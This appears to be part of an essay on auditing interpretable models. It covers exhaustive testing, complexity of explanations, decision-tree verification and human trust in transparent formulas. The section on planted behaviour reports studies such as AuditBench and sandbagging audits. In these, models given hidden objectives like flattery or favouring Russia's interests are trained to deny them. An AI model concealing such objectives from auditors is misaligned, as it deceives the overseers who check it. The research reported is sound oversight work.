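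Testing every possible input, where feasible, exposes errors that samples miss. *What Accuracy Hides* examined programs that count how often each number occurs in a list. One of them had a perfect score on its test set but answered 6 for a list of seven 4s. Its code showed that it counted the seven 4s correctly, but its possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7.

The researchers then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers from 0 to 5, and it failed on 42. A random test of 2,000 of these lists would have missed all 42 about 78 percent of the time. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models made no errors on any list. The same approach worked less well for sorting, where only one of five retrained models made no errors.

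A solver can search for an input that a program gets wrong without running the program on every input. The auditor translates the program into logical constraints and adds the constraint that the answer is wrong. The solver then looks for an input that satisfies all of them or a proof that none exists. On the double histogram task, the solver took about 100 minutes to prove that none of the only 46,656 possible lists of six numbers produces a wrong answer. It had not finished with lists of seven after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 of them instead. For this program, brute force was more practical than the solver, even though every step of the program was readable.

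Readable structure could still shorten the search if it showed that the output depends on only a few words. But the best name-labelling program has two layers of eight heads, so its output at one position can combine the contents of up to (1 + 8)² = 81 positions, which is more than the longest sentence it reads contains.

### When structure shortens the search

For some kinds of model, a computer can answer exact questions about a single decision without trying every input. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard these questions are to answer for decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. All the models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer.

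Suppose a loan model of this kind has 52 binary inputs. The bank tells an applicant that a missed payment and a low income were enough for a refusal, whatever the other 50 inputs were. To check this by brute force, an auditor would have to run 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, applications.

In a decision tree, the auditor follows both branches wherever the tree tests one of the other 50 inputs, and looks for a path that ends in approval. The work grows only with the size of the tree. In a linear model, the auditor sets each of the 50 inputs to whichever value gives the higher score and checks whether the total reaches the approval threshold, which takes 50 steps. For neural networks, no method is fast in every case unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is wrong.

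In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs alone guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Slow | Fast | Slower still |
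| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | Fast | Slow | Slow |

Neural networks are never the easiest models to analyze, but models that people usually consider readable are not always easy either. Finding the shortest complete reason for a decision is slow even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting is slow for linear models, but a computer can approximate the count quickly, which is not possible for neural networks in general.

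The source of the difficulty that Barceló and colleagues identified also applies to printed transformer programs, though they did not study these. A neural network can compute any logical formula, and some questions about formulas are hard for every known method. The lookup tables in a printed program can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a large enough program can also compute any formula. Those questions therefore remain hard to answer about the whole program, even for an auditor who understands each table.

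These results describe the worst case, and a particular program may be much easier to check. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of readability, which most researchers define in terms of people. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends their approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic, which is usually what a regulator wants to understand.

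### Proofs about decision trees

Trees can make proofs possible where running every input is not. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained neural networks to control simple systems and then trained decision trees to imitate them. In each round, the current tree controls the system, and the researchers record which move the network would have made in every state the tree reaches. The next tree learns from all the examples so far. An example counts for more if a mistake there would be costly:

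weight of a state = value of the best move − value of the worst move

One system was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. The ball's position and speed can take any value within a range, so tests can't cover every case. But the tree divides the possible states into regions. Within a region, the paddle always makes the same move and a linear formula gives the next state, so a solver can check the whole region at once.

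Bastani and colleagues also had to reduce an endless game to a finite one. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step, so it can travel to the bottom and back within 40 steps. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the player never loses.

The solver found a failure that the tests had missed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired version never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the failure. Each check took less than five seconds.

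A test on the original Atari version of Pong measured how far a game state could shift before the controller changed its move. When the controller was a decision tree with 769 nodes, this took under three seconds per state. When it was a neural network, a specialised solver needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

These proofs cover the trees, not the networks they imitate. The failure near the edge of the screen did not occur in the original network, which may have failures of its own. A bank could rely on such a proof only if it made its decisions with the tree. The method also works from a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. A loan form can supply numbers of this kind, but an applicant's letter can't. Trees also grow as tasks get harder. One that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still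 scored slightly below the network, with 4,014 points against 4,189.

### Reading the whole program

An auditor who wants to know whether a program does something nobody asked for has no particular variable to trace or output to search for, so they must read the whole program. The 300-line sorting program had no recognisable method, and longer programs are worse. *What Accuracy Hides* examined two programs that list the different numbers in a sequence from most to least frequent. Each has more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLP layers.

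For the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the error to the scores for the second place:

| Contribution | Score for "3" | Score for "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The program correctly counted four 4s. But the weights on that count lowered the score for "3" much more than the score for "4", which reversed their order. The researchers could explain this one error precisely, but they did not work out the program's overall method.

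The lines that count are correct, so someone reading only the code would find nothing wrong. The error comes from how the classifier weighs the count against everything else. A preference for one estate agent's clients could be hidden in the same way, spread over weights that each look harmless.

### People with a transparent model

Even a model that fits on one screen may not help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first three, some people had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the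 same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. They did this for ten ordinary apartments, then for two unusual ones. One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was far too high.

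People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted their model's predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who could not.

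The later experiments tested possible explanations:

| Experiment | People | Setting | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US average | Smaller correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Smaller correction |
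| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. This fits the findings that a simple warning removed the effect and that the people with the most information, those who saw the eight-input formula, made the largest errors on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments.

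The participants were members of the public who priced one apartment after another, which is closer to a loan officer's work than to an audit. The researchers did something closer to an audit when they read the formula, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and chose the three-bathroom apartment to expose this. Transparency helped them find the flaw, although it later made participants less likely to correct it. A regulator could therefore benefit from a readable loan model even if the bank's staff do not. The third experiment also suggests that, as a precaution, auditors could write down what the model should do in a given case before looking at how it works.

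### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and scoring auditors who don't know what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this by giving a standard language model a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a larger version of the exercise, reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

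AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour. The auditor is an AI agent that investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent with a tool that used another language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal states helped less. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confession. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the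 behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent for the hardest.

These figures overstate the auditor's ability. The agent gets ten guesses, so it can be wrong nine times and still succeed, and every model has something to find, so it never has to recognize a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a similar exercise, and a human team classified only one of five models correctly, then two of five with more tools.

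*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports better results from internal features. The study planted three objectives in each of two language models, including one to promote an invented dessert brand. Comparing the models' features with those of reference models revealed some whose strongest examples named the brand. But the comparison used conversations in which the objective was already apparent, and an auditor would first have to find such a conversation.

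The studies of Transformer Programs, OpenAI's sparse transformers and Steerling-8B include no exercise of this kind, so no one has directly tested the premise that audits of structured models are better than audits of standard ones. Transformer Programs cannot hold a conversation, which makes them too limited for most of AuditBench's behaviours. Steerling-8B can hold one, so researchers could plant the same behaviours in it and in a comparable standard model.

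### AI agents as readers

AI agents can read thousands of lines of code much faster than a person, so a program's length may soon matter less. *What Accuracy Hides* used AI tools to help analyse its results and still did not recover the ranking programs' methods. However, it does not describe asking an agent to explain a whole program, so this is only weak evidence about what agents can do.

An auditor could check an agent's conclusions about a printed program rather than trust them. If the agent claims that no function reads the postcode, a short script can check this. If the agent claims that a 700-line program sorts by counting smaller numbers, the auditor can write that rule in a few lines and compare the two programs' outputs on the same inputs, or on every input if there are few enough. Agents have written descriptions of neurons in standard transformers too, but an auditor can usually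 test those only on samples of text.

Agents could help with proofs too. In the Pong example, people noticed that following the ball for 40 steps was enough, which made the proof manageable. An agent could look for similar shortcuts in larger programs, and a solver could check whether each one is valid.

Better agents do not automatically give structured models an advantage. The cheap experiments of Karvonen and colleagues show that they make standard transformers easier to audit too. Agents also do not always use their tools well. In AuditBench, agents with a basic text-completion tool did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for the tools that read internal states, and the tools still did not help.

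An agent also cannot run a program on 10¹²⁸ inputs, or find a short description where none exists. If a loan program consists of several hundred overlapping rules, even a perfect description will be long, and the regulator will still have to decide which rules are acceptable.
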